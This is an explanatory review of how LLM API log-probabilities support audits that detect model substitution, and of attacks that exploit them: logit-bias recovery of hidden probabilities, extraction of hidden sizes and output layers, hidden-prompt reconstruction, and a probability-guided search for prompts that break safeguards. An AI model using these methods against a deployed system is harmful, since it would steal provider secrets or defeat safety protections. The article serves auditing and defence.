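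Across 100 prompts per model, the results pointed to FP32 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and to BF16 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The companies haven't confirmed this.

The method uses twenty log-probabilities, but five should be enough to tell BF16 from FP32. A random number between 1 and 2 has about a 0.26% chance of being close enough to a BF16 value to pass as one. The first log-probability only supplies the candidates, so a false match requires the other four to all pass by chance. With 65,536 candidates, the chance of this happening is roughly 65,536 × 0.0026⁴, or about three in a million.

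Five log-probabilities are less reliable than twenty for telling BF16 from an 8-bit format. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, the same spacing as the gaps in OpenAI's notebook. One 8-bit format, FP8 E4M3, includes every multiple of 0.125 from −2 to 2. If all the log-probabilities in a list lie within 4 of one another, adding a different constant to them can put the recovered logits in that range, where they look like 8-bit numbers. The five weather tokens span only 3.7, so they could be misread. Twenty tokens usually span more, although GPT-4o's logits still looked like 8-bit numbers on 3% of prompts. With a top-5 limit, prompts with a nearly certain answer would help because their log-probabilities can span more. The five tokens after "The capital of France is" span 11.5.

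A change in the detected format would be good evidence that the provider had altered its set-up. An unchanged format is much weaker evidence that the set-up is the same, because a provider could store the weights in 4 bits and still calculate the logits in BF16. Adding a little random noise to the returned log-probabilities would defeat the method.

### Methods that need only text

Model equality testing works with any API that returns text. Gao and colleagues take 25 prompts and collect an average of ten replies to each from the API and from a trusted reference, with up to 50 tokens per reply. For two replies to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

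D = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the API) − 2 × (average matches between them)

Suppose two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies match at 14, and a reference reply and an API reply match at 10. D is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sources served the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to 0. A permutation test tests whether D is larger than chance would explain.

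In the summer of 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test's low score on TinyChange is consistent with this result, because most of TinyChange's alterations are far smaller than the quantization and watermarking that the test was built to detect.

B3IT, developed after logprob tracking, is a cheaper method that detects changes from text alone. It uses prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely first token. At a temperature of 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but when two tokens tie, small variations between runs determine which one the model returns. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. Rounding makes ties common enough that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found at least one such prompt on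 76% of 131 endpoints.

B3IT sends five of these prompts three times each. A prompt whose two tokens are still tied gives the same token all three times with probability 1/4, so a repeated token on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do this by chance only about once in a thousand checks. On a larger version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, close to logprob tracking. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different one. None of the 37 changes found by logprob tracking has been confirmed as strongly.

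*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) checks a model's identity by asking questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased in its own way. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in each of four languages and compared the distributions of their answers, at a total cost of $34.44.

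With all 40 combinations, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of substitutes. That is too high to accuse a provider based on one test. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 endpoints that served the right one. The genuine comparisons also came from two halves of the same data, and the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference came from a different provider.

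Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address a harder problem, in which a provider sends perhaps one request in ten to a cheaper model. An average over all replies would hardly move, so API-TAIL looks for individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. Like the rank-based test, it needs a local copy of the model. For each reply, it calculates

z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

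Here s_t is the negative log-probability of token t, H_t is the entropy at that position (the expected value of s_t), and σ_t² is the variance of s_t. A reply with z above 3 is far more surprising than the claimed model's usual output.

Honest providers can produce surprising replies too, for example by using a higher temperature. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature that brings the average z value across all replies closest to zero. It then counts the replies whose z value is still above 3. To set the limit for this count, the auditor runs the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and takes the highest limit that any of them requires. On short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit is 7 out of 200.

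| Method | Requests to the API | False alarms | Share of real differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 250 | 5% by design | median 77.4%, for quantized or watermarked models |
| Single-token answers, 8 combinations | about 120 | 10.6% | 89.4%, for a different model |
| Single-token answers, 40 combinations | about 600 | 7.3% | 92.7%, for a different model |
| API-TAIL | 200 | at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | 33–100%, for 10% of replies from a closely related model |

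The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because the methods were used to detect different things. Mei and colleagues did compare methods directly, and found that model equality testing and the rank-based test never detected a 10% substitution. But they used their own adaptations of both tests and set the limits high enough to allow for every legitimate setting. In the main comparison, their version of model equality testing also had only two replies per prompt from each source. The result shows that partial substitution is hard to detect under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the two tests are useless.

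API-TAIL also shows that a short list can make a substitute harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues calculated the scores from only the top twenty tokens, power didn't change on short replies, but it fell from 0.69 to 0.08 on Qwen replies of up to 400 tokens, because the claimed model often gives low ranks to the tokens that reveal a substitute.

The cheapest methods, B3IT and Bruckner's questions, depend on the first token the model writes, which the user can't see if the model's reasoning is hidden. B3IT also requires setting the temperature, which OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 rules out. An auditor could still compare complete replies with an earlier sample, but would have to pay for the reasoning behind hundreds of replies.

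### Innocent causes of a difference

A statistically significant difference doesn't show that a provider has cheated. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, model equality testing flagged a Mistral endpoint every time because the API left out the space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, it flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. Different hardware can also produce a difference. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama model on two types of graphics card, the rank-based test reported a difference in 9.4% of trials and model equality testing in 14.2%, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the hardware had no effect.

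Undocumented settings can look like substitution. The developer of Qwen appears to apply a repetition penalty on its own endpoint. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of the settings they treated as legitimate, API-TAIL flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on whether the user wanted to check the weights or the whole service.

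Bruckner found that the same model often behaved differently at two providers. In 10 of 34 same-model pairs, the two deployments differed more than the most similar 5% of different-model pairs did. Different models were typically much further apart than this, so the paper overstates the result when it says these deployments differ more than two different models typically do. Updated weights or openly declared quantization could explain many of these cases.

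*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It found that one service's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. But the paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Providers that recognise an audit

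A dishonest provider could send audit queries to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, since an hourly request for one token in reply to "x" is easy to spot. It could also store an old list of log-probabilities and return it with a little noise. Chauvin and colleagues reply that storing answers for every possible prompt would take too much memory, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would.

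Auditors can make their queries harder to recognise by varying them. In Chauvin and colleagues' tests, prompts of up to 33 tokens worked about as well as the single letter, so auditors could use ordinary-looking questions. They would need to record baseline answers for each question in advance. Bruckner suggests rewording the one-word questions for every audit, but hasn't tested whether the answers stay the same when the wording changes.

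The rank-based test and API-TAIL use prompts from real conversations and send each one only once, so a provider has little to distinguish the tests from ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use a substitute model only for prompts where that model's replies would look normal.

The provider can also make substitution harder to detect by doing it less often. When the previous version of Qwen wrote 5% of the short replies, API-TAIL detected the substitution in 9% of audits with 200 requests and 17% of audits with 400. When it wrote 25%, the detection rates were 73% and 96%.

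## Recovering hidden probabilities and what they give away

The tests in the previous section use only what a provider chooses to return. Outsiders could once get much more, because many APIs that limited log-probabilities to the top five tokens also let users set a logit bias. Users could combine the two features to recover the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Someone with the full distributions can work out the size of a model's hidden state, one layer of its weights and sometimes a prompt that the user was not supposed to see.

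### Bringing a hidden token into the list

A top-k limit hides a token only while the token ranks below k, and a logit bias can raise its rank. If a user adds a bias b to the logit of a token with probability p, the token's new probability is

p' = p e^b / (1 − p + p e^b)

A token with one chance in a million would normally be far outside a top-5 list. With a bias of 15, e^b is about 3.27 million, so p' = 3.27 / (1 + 3.27), or about 0.77. The token is now at the top of the list, and the user can solve the equation for the original probability:

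p = p' / (p' + (1 − p') e^b)

The bias can be too small or too large. With b = 5, the token's probability rises only to about 0.00015, which may be too low to reach the list. With b = 100, the largest value OpenAI allowed, p' is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, and the formula wrongly gives p = 1.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing the promoted token with an unbiased one in the same list. Suppose " windy" has a probability of 0.005 in the weather example. A bias of 5 raises it to 0.427 and lowers " sunny" from 0.62 to 0.357. The log-odds of " windy" over " sunny" are now 0.18. Subtracting the bias gives −4.82, and adding the original log-probability of " sunny", −0.478, gives −5.298, the logarithm of 0.005.

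The comparison token takes one place in the list, so a top-5 API reveals the log-probabilities of four new tokens per request. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests for a single position.

Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* explains that a negative bias can extend the list downwards. If the user applies a large enough negative bias to the five listed weather tokens, the next five appear, and the remaining tokens share nearly all the probability instead of their original 0.045. " windy" would show a probability of about 0.11, and multiplying that by 0.045 recovers its original probability of 0.005. Ten requests would list the top fifty tokens, which is all many honest users would want.

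### Recovery from text alone

Users can still recover log-probabilities that an API withholds if it lets them set a logit bias. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that needs only the text of the reply. At a temperature of 0, the model writes " sunny" until the bias on " windy" exceeds the gap between their logits, which is 4.82. A bias of 4 produces " sunny" and a bias of 5 produces " windy", so the user learns that the gap is between 4 and 5. Each further request halves that range.

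Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the cost of several methods. The precision column shows how many binary digits of the recovered logits were correct on average, so each extra bit halves the error:

| What the API returns | Requests per token | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5, one used for comparison | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| Top 5, all used for new tokens | 0.64 | 11.5 bits |
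| Top 1, with a bias of 0 or −1 only | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| Text only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |
| Text only, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 bits |

The best text-only method needs about fifteen times as many requests as the best list-based one. The text-only method saves requests by biasing many tokens at once, since learning which of many tokens the model chose is more informative than learning whether it chose one particular token.

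The third row covers an API that Carlini and colleagues considered stricter than any provider would build. Lowering the logit of " cloudy" by 1 shifts some of its probability to other tokens and raises " sunny" from 0.62 to 0.715. A caller can calculate the probability of " cloudy" from the size of that rise. But if a token's probability is one in a million, lowering its logit by 1 changes the probability of " sunny" by less than one part in a million, which ordinary rounding can hide.

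Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimate that recovering one full distribution from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, takes 25,000 requests with a top-5 list and 800,000 with text alone. The text-only figure looks too low because it seems to use a base-10 logarithm. A search that halves the range each time would need about 27 requests per token at the stated precision, or 2.7 million in total. Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API switched between several slightly different distributions for the same prompt. Working out which one each reply came from raised the top-5 estimate to 133,000 requests.

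### Why full outputs reveal the hidden size

The hidden state that a model multiplies by its output matrix to get the logits is much shorter than the vocabulary, with perhaps 4,096 numbers for 100,000 tokens, so the logits can't vary freely. Here is an invented model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers:

| Token | Row of the matrix | Prompt A, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt C, hidden state (5, 5) |
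|---|---|---|---|---|
| " sunny" | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| " cloudy" | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| " warm" | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| " cold" | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The logits for prompt C equal those for prompt A plus twice those for prompt B. The logits for any other prompt would also be a weighted sum of those for A and B, because the two numbers in the hidden state determine all four logits. An outsider who collected outputs for many prompts would find that only two were independent, and could conclude that the hidden state has two numbers. An API returns log-probabilities instead of logits, but the same relation holds for the log-odds of each token against " sunny".

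This structure also reduces the number of requests needed to recover later distributions. An outsider who already has the logits for A and B needs only the first two logits for C to work out the mixture and calculate the other two. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each new distribution would take about 800 requests instead of at least 20,000. The outsider must first collect one full distribution for each number in the hidden state, but can then share the result with others.

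Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no output is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. The singular values drop sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden size of 2,048, the drop comes after 2,047 values. The method estimated the hidden size to within one for five of the six open models that Carlini and colleagues tested. It gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 directions.

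### OpenAI's hidden sizes and output layers

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right, but asked them not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
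| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The output matrices of ada and babbage were the first precise weights extracted from a commercial language model through its API. Different matrices can produce the same outputs, so the recovered matrices are not exact copies. In the toy model, for example, doubling the first column of the matrix and halving the first number in every hidden state would leave every logit unchanged. Carlini and colleagues had to correct for this kind of ambiguity before they could check their result, and the remaining error was below 0.0007.

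The last layer is a small part of a model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, its matrix has about 410 million numbers, or 6% of a model with 7 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because those layers are not simple matrix multiplications. They also see no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer.

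Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and exploited it in a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 distributions and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, since designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the width look larger. Most models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo used a similar number for each token.

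That guess is much less certain than the sizes in the table. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it, and Carlini and colleagues tested different versions. Their results include babbage-002, whose hidden size of 1,536 is not a power of two. The measured range contains 4,608, which is a multiple of 512, so faulty outputs are not the only explanation for a drop above 4,096.

### Recovering hidden prompts

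A hidden system prompt leaves traces in the next-token distribution. Morris and colleagues showed how long such traces last by replacing one word at the start of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. Further into the text, the KL divergence between the original and altered distributions could fall to almost zero, but the exact probabilities still differed. Much of the remaining information was in the low-probability tokens that a top-5 list omits.

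A second model, trained to reconstruct a prompt from the full distribution over the next token, recovered 27% of held-out prompts exactly for Llama 2 7B and 23% for the chat version. The prompts had at most 64 tokens.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the distributions at many positions of the reply. This helps because a word from the prompt may not affect the output much until the model reaches the relevant part of its answer. Because the outputs lie in a low-dimensional space, the method needs only about as many log-probabilities per position as the hidden state has numbers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would be about 4,600 instead of 100,277.

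The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly:

| Method | Access it assumes | Prompts similar to the training data | Code prompts | Requests to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | full distribution at one position | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Text-only method from 2024 | replies only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | thousands of log-probabilities at each of 64 positions | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

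These figures overstate the danger to system prompts, which are what outsiders usually want. Nazir and colleagues scored the recovered prompts by token F1, which measures word overlap and has a maximum of 100. Their method reached 89 on ordinary prompts but only 34 and 38 on two sets of system prompts. Training on 50 examples from each set raised those scores to 44 and 51. A reconstruction at that level might reveal a system prompt's subject, but not its exact instructions.

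The reconstruction model also works poorly on models it wasn't trained for. When Nazir and colleagues applied their model to Mistral 7B without retraining, its F1 was 38, compared with 61 for the text-only method. For the base version of Llama 2, the best of a set of written requests to reveal the prompt recovered 62% of code prompts, while the log-probability method recovered 48%.

None of these log-probability methods works from an ordinary top-5 list without a logit bias, but short lists can still leak information about a model's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the twenty largest logits, and they reliably identified many of the input's attributes. A few attributes reveal far less than the full text, but they may be enough to expose something private.

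### Identifying a model by its outputs

The space that contains a model's outputs can also identify the model. In the toy example, the logit of " sunny" is always halfway between those of " cloudy" and " cold", and the same is true of their log-probabilities. A different matrix would almost certainly break that rule. An auditor who knows the rule can check whether one full output is consistent with the model without knowing the prompt.

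Finlayson and colleagues tested this on successive saved versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found that an output fitted only the version that produced it. They also suggest how to infer what changed in a live service, which the tracking methods in the previous section can't do. If the probabilities change but the space stays the same, the provider may have edited the system prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space changes too, the provider has altered the output matrix. A provider could still hide a stolen open-weight model by fine-tuning it slightly, so a failed match doesn't prove that two models are unrelated.

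A dishonest provider could also fake this signature by extracting another model's space through an API and inventing outputs that lie inside it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter check. Most current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the output layer, which puts every hidden state on a sphere. The output layer stretches and rotates that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. A genuine output must lie on the ellipse, so the auditor reverses the output layer's calculation and checks whether the result has the right length.

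In tests on four open models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The check even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the one saved just before it.

Forging this signature is hard because the best known methods require finding the ellipse first. The number of requests needed grows faster than the cube of the hidden size, and the computing time grows with its sixth power. Finlayson and colleagues found the ellipse for a model with a hidden size of 64, but the same calculation would take about 69 billion times as long at 4,096. They can't rule out an undiscovered shortcut.

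The auditor needs the ellipse to check an output, but anyone who has it can also forge outputs. Finlayson and colleagues therefore compare the ellipse to a secret key that a provider could share with a trusted auditor. The auditor also needs at least as many log-probabilities as there are numbers in the hidden state. Five are far too few, because almost any five values would be consistent with a large model's output space.

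*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) instead uses the order in which a model ranks tokens as a signature. Any change to the weights changes this signature completely, so it can confirm an exact copy but can't recognise a modified one. The paper also points out that, although the evidence shows the ellipse itself is hard to recover, someone might be able to forge single outputs without recovering it. That question remains open for both signatures.

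### Defences and their costs

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI appeared to be relying on the high cost of text-only recovery. A provider can leave attackers with only that method by calculating the list before it applies the bias, so that promoting a token no longer puts it there. Honest users lose little, since they can still use the bias and still get the list, which describes the unmodified model.

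The two 2024 papers discuss several other defences:

| Defence | Effect on recovery | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove log-probabilities, keep the bias | makes it slower | no confidence scores or model tracking from log-probabilities |
| Remove the logit bias | stops the methods above | no fine control over which words appear |
| Allow only a list of banned tokens | stops hidden-size extraction | no way to make a token more likely |
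| Forbid using both features together | makes it about ten times as expensive | no log-probabilities for biased replies |
| Add noise to the logits | stops it if there is enough noise | less useful outputs |
| Limit biased requests per prompt | stops it if users can't evade the limit | tracking of requests across all users |
| Redesign the output layer | removes the low-dimensional space | none directly, but the provider needs a new, possibly slower model |

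Removing the logit bias setting is the simplest reliable defence, but people use the setting for more than banning words. Researchers have used it to keep replies within a required format and to imitate fine-tuning. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a method that learns a single set of biases from a model's replies and applies it at every token. Among other things, this can shorten reasoning by favouring words that lead to a conclusion. Customers without access to the weights could adapt a model this way only if the provider kept the setting.

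Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens would preserve its most common use. Carlini and colleagues say it would also prevent their attack. Users could still find some hidden tokens if the provider calculates the log-probabilities after applying the ban, because users who ban the top five would see the next five. Capping the number of banned tokens would limit this, and OpenAI already capped logit bias at 300 tokens per request.

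Carlini and colleagues also describe a decoy in which the provider adds extra directions to the output matrix and fills them with random noise too weak to noticeably affect the replies. In their demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768. Auditors, like attackers, would get the wrong size.

### Hidden size without a logit bias

These defences make recovery harder, but some information can still get out. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's hidden size from an API that has no logit bias and returns a log-probability only for the token the model generated. Its method, NightVision, sends prompts that mix emoji, Braille and different alphabets, which make the model uncertain enough to produce thousands of different next tokens. It samples each prompt many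 times and keeps the tokens that came up for every prompt. The log-probabilities of these tokens form a table from which singular value analysis can estimate the hidden size.

Across 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and twelve were within 10%. By also measuring how long the model took to start replying, NightVision estimated the number of layers and parameters, with an average error of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

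For models with billions of parameters, NightVision used more than 200 billion tokens. At one dollar per million tokens, that would cost over $200,000 for a rough estimate, whereas Carlini and colleagues got the exact size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200. The restrictions therefore made this kind of extraction much more expensive, but not impossible. NightVision also can't run on models that return no log-probabilities, such as GPT-6.2.

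### A leak through rounding

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so in exact arithmetic neither full log-probabilities nor the text-only search can reveal a constant added to all the logits. But in October, Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can reveal this constant through token choices alone.

As in the earlier test of number formats, larger numbers have wider gaps between them. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits. It can distinguish 9.90 from 9.93, but it rounds 10.03 to 10.0. Now take two models whose logits differ only by a constant of 0.1, and add a bias of 2 to the first token and 4.03 to the second:

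| | First token | Second token | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 8.00 and 6.00 | 10.0 | 10.03, rounded to 10.0 | first, if it wins ties |
| Logits 7.90 and 5.90 | 9.90 | 9.93 | second |

Both models give the two tokens identical probabilities, but their replies differ. Chen and Gong can find the exact original values of two logits in at most 52 requests by choosing biases that push the logits across such a boundary. If the other logits are already known relative to one of these two, the values of all the logits can be worked out.

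This limit holds only if the service adds the bias in 32-bit arithmetic with a single rounding step, always chooses the highest-scoring token, breaks ties in a fixed way and produces identical logits each time. The outsider must also know roughly what range the logits are in. When Chen and Gong chose one range per model in advance, they recovered 504 of 704 test cases across 11 open models. Of the rest, 103 gave wrong answers and 97 gave none.

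A search over several ranges and token pairs worked better. On Qwen3-0.6B, it succeeded for all 128 inputs in each of three common serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, running on the researchers' own servers. It used about 118 requests per input on average. In a separate test, changing the batch size from 1 to 4 changed the recovered logits for 15 of 16 inputs. The search would be harder on a busy commercial service, where batches change constantly.

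The constant has no effect on the model's replies, so learning it alone is of little use. But it helps complete the extraction of the output layer, since relative logits leave one shared component of the matrix unknown. Chen and Gong used only token choices to recover the whole output layer, up to the usual ambiguity, of a tiny model with a 512-token vocabulary and a hidden size of 64. Even the smallest test took 1.37 million token choices. About 98% of these were used to find the relative logits, which older methods could already recover.

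They propose subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2, so they give the same results whatever bias is added. In a controlled test, models whose logits differed only by a constant gave different replies in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons. The fix reduced that number to zero. Doing the subtraction after adding the bias left all 2,578 differences in place, because the rounding had already happened.

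This fix has almost no effect on honest users. None of 9,216 random bias settings led to a different token. Among 3,168 settings chosen to make two tokens almost equally likely, 369 did, and in every case the two were tied after rounding. But the fix hides only the shared constant. A user who can still set a logit bias can recover the differences between logits, and therefore every probability, from text alone.

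## Deciding how much outside users should see

A provider can stop most of these leaks by returning no log-probabilities, but its customers and auditors then lose the tests that depend on them. It can instead limit how many tokens it returns log-probabilities for, who receives them, and how many requests each user may make.

### The case for disclosure

The article that O'Reilly reprinted from the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum* argues that developers need more log-probabilities to judge reliability, because they now use language models in medicine and law, where it matters whether a model nearly gave a different answer. It proposes that providers return at least the top twenty tokens at every position, including in the reasoning, and suggests a separate, more advanced interface for developers who want it. The article describes withholding the numbers as "a policy choice, not a technical limitation"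 and argues that returning them would cost almost nothing.

Log-probabilities improve reliability only if developers test them against known answers, because some models are usually wrong despite confidence above 90%. Developers can't run that test if the provider withholds the log-probabilities.

Withdrawing log-probabilities also makes research harder to repeat. Studies of emergent misalignment have calculated judge scores by weighting each possible score by its probability. Nobody can do this with GPT-6.2 as the judge. Researchers could sample many scores instead, but that costs more and has more random error.

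Finlayson and colleagues argue that even unintended leaks can help hold providers accountable. A customer who can detect an unannounced update has more reason to trust the provider, and an auditor can check a model's identity without seeing its weights. They think these benefits outweigh the harm, partly because knowing the hidden size wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. Their argument is weaker for hidden prompts. They treated prompt recovery as a known threat that their method only made cheaper, but later work also made it much more accurate.

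The case for giving auditors more than a model's text is that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can find failures but can't try enough inputs to rule them out. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this "black-box" access and count token probabilities as a form of "grey-box" access.

Token probabilities also make it possible to run a guided search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. Suppose an edit to a dangerous request raises the probability that the reply starts with "Sure" from 0.0001 to 0.001. In a hundred sampled replies, probably none would start with "Sure" before or after the edit. The probabilities show the tenfold rise, so the auditor keeps the edit and tries another. With a top-5 limit, "Sure" might not appear in the list until the search had nearly succeeded.

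Casper and colleagues want auditors to have much more than log-probabilities, including weights, gradients, the ability to fine-tune the model, and documents about its development. They describe many searches guided by probabilities as inefficient versions of what gradients allow. Their argument therefore supports the view that log-probabilities are better than text alone but not enough for a rigorous audit. It doesn't justify giving log-probabilities to every customer, because the same searches help people who want to misuse the model.

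Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more cautious. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit and place access to log-probabilities between access to text alone and access to the weights. They warn that broader access could weaken a company's competitive position or help attackers. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, so that the claim being tested determines how much access the auditor needs.

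Using only the text of replies, users can show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100 replies if they sample about 300 and find no failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, log-probabilities could replace nearly all the sampling if the failure is a single token, such as an unwanted tool-call marker.

### The case for withholding

Providers have said little about why they restrict log-probabilities. Neither OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 nor Google's forum reply about Gemini explains why they are unavailable. The O'Reilly article presents distillation as the argument for withholding them, but doesn't quote Anthropic or any other provider making it. The clearest evidence of a motive is that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 after learning of the extraction attack.

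The security argument against showing log-probabilities is much weaker for a short list of them that the provider calculates before applying any logit bias, because the known way to estimate a model's hidden size without logit bias is expensive and imprecise.

Finlayson and colleagues guess that providers withhold full distributions partly because of the amount of data. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing the probabilities for a trillion tokens of Llama 3 output would take 128 petabytes, or 128 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the probabilities for a 500-token reply would be 64 megabytes. This is a good reason not to send the full distribution by default, but it doesn't apply to a list of five or twenty probabilities.

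Showing log-probabilities to outside users could also create more support work. Customers would ask why identical requests return different values, what −9999 means, and why an answer with 97% probability was wrong. Some would build thresholds into their products and complain when a model update changed the probabilities. A separate interface with clear warnings would reduce this work while still letting some users see the numbers.

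### How a student model learns from a list

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's text or its probabilities. For probabilities, the usual loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's, as *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) explains. Training lowers the student's logit for a token if the student's probability is above the teacher's, and raises it if below.

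Suppose the teacher produces the weather list and writes " sunny". The student currently gives " cloudy" 0.10 and " windy" 0.005, while the teacher gives them 0.21 and 0.005:

| What the student sees | Effect on " cloudy" | Effect on " windy" |
|---|---|---|
| The word " sunny" | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |
| The top five probabilities | rises towards 0.22 | falls towards 0 |
| The full distribution | rises towards 0.21 | stays at 0.005 |

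Training on the single word moves the student's probability for " cloudy" in the wrong direction. The error averages out over many replies, because the teacher would write " cloudy" in about 21 of every 100. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) notes that text doesn't show the teacher's confidence in its alternatives. That is true of one reply, but repeated samples gradually reveal that confidence. Log-probabilities mainly let a student learn the same thing from fewer replies.

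A log-probability for only one token adds much less. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) shows that when the list holds only the teacher's most likely token, the training step equals the step for ordinary text multiplied by that token's probability. In the example, the student would take a step towards " sunny" 62% as large as usual and learn nothing about " cloudy".

### What five or twenty tokens are worth

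A five-token limit does not necessarily prevent distillation. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiments, student models trained on a plain top-5 list did worse than those trained with no teacher, but a simple repair is to give the missing probability to whichever token actually came next in the training text. If that token was " windy", it would get the missing 0.045.

The next table shows the results for student models with 300 million parameters. The middle column is the share of the full distribution's benefit, measured by loss, that each list provided. The last column is the student's average score on language tasks when given no worked examples.

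| Tokens in the list | Share of the benefit | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0% | 40.4 |
| 1 | −5% | 41.3 |
| 5 | 44% | 42.4 |
| 10 | 61% | 42.4 |
| 20 | 73% | 42.9 |
| 100 | 97% | 43.0 |
| Full distribution | 100% | 42.1 |

By this measure, a limit of five removes a little over half the benefit and a limit of twenty removes about a quarter. On the task score, five tokens did as well as the full distribution. The small differences between the longer lists are probably noise, since the full distribution came out below several of them.

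In a larger test, student models with 3 billion parameters learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The full distribution raised the task score from 55.6 to 57.5, and a plain top-12 list, without the repair, raised it to 56.6. But when another model graded the students' written answers, the top-12 student averaged 58.0, lower than the 60.2 for the student without a teacher. Short lists can therefore help or harm a student, depending on how the trainer uses them and what the test measures.

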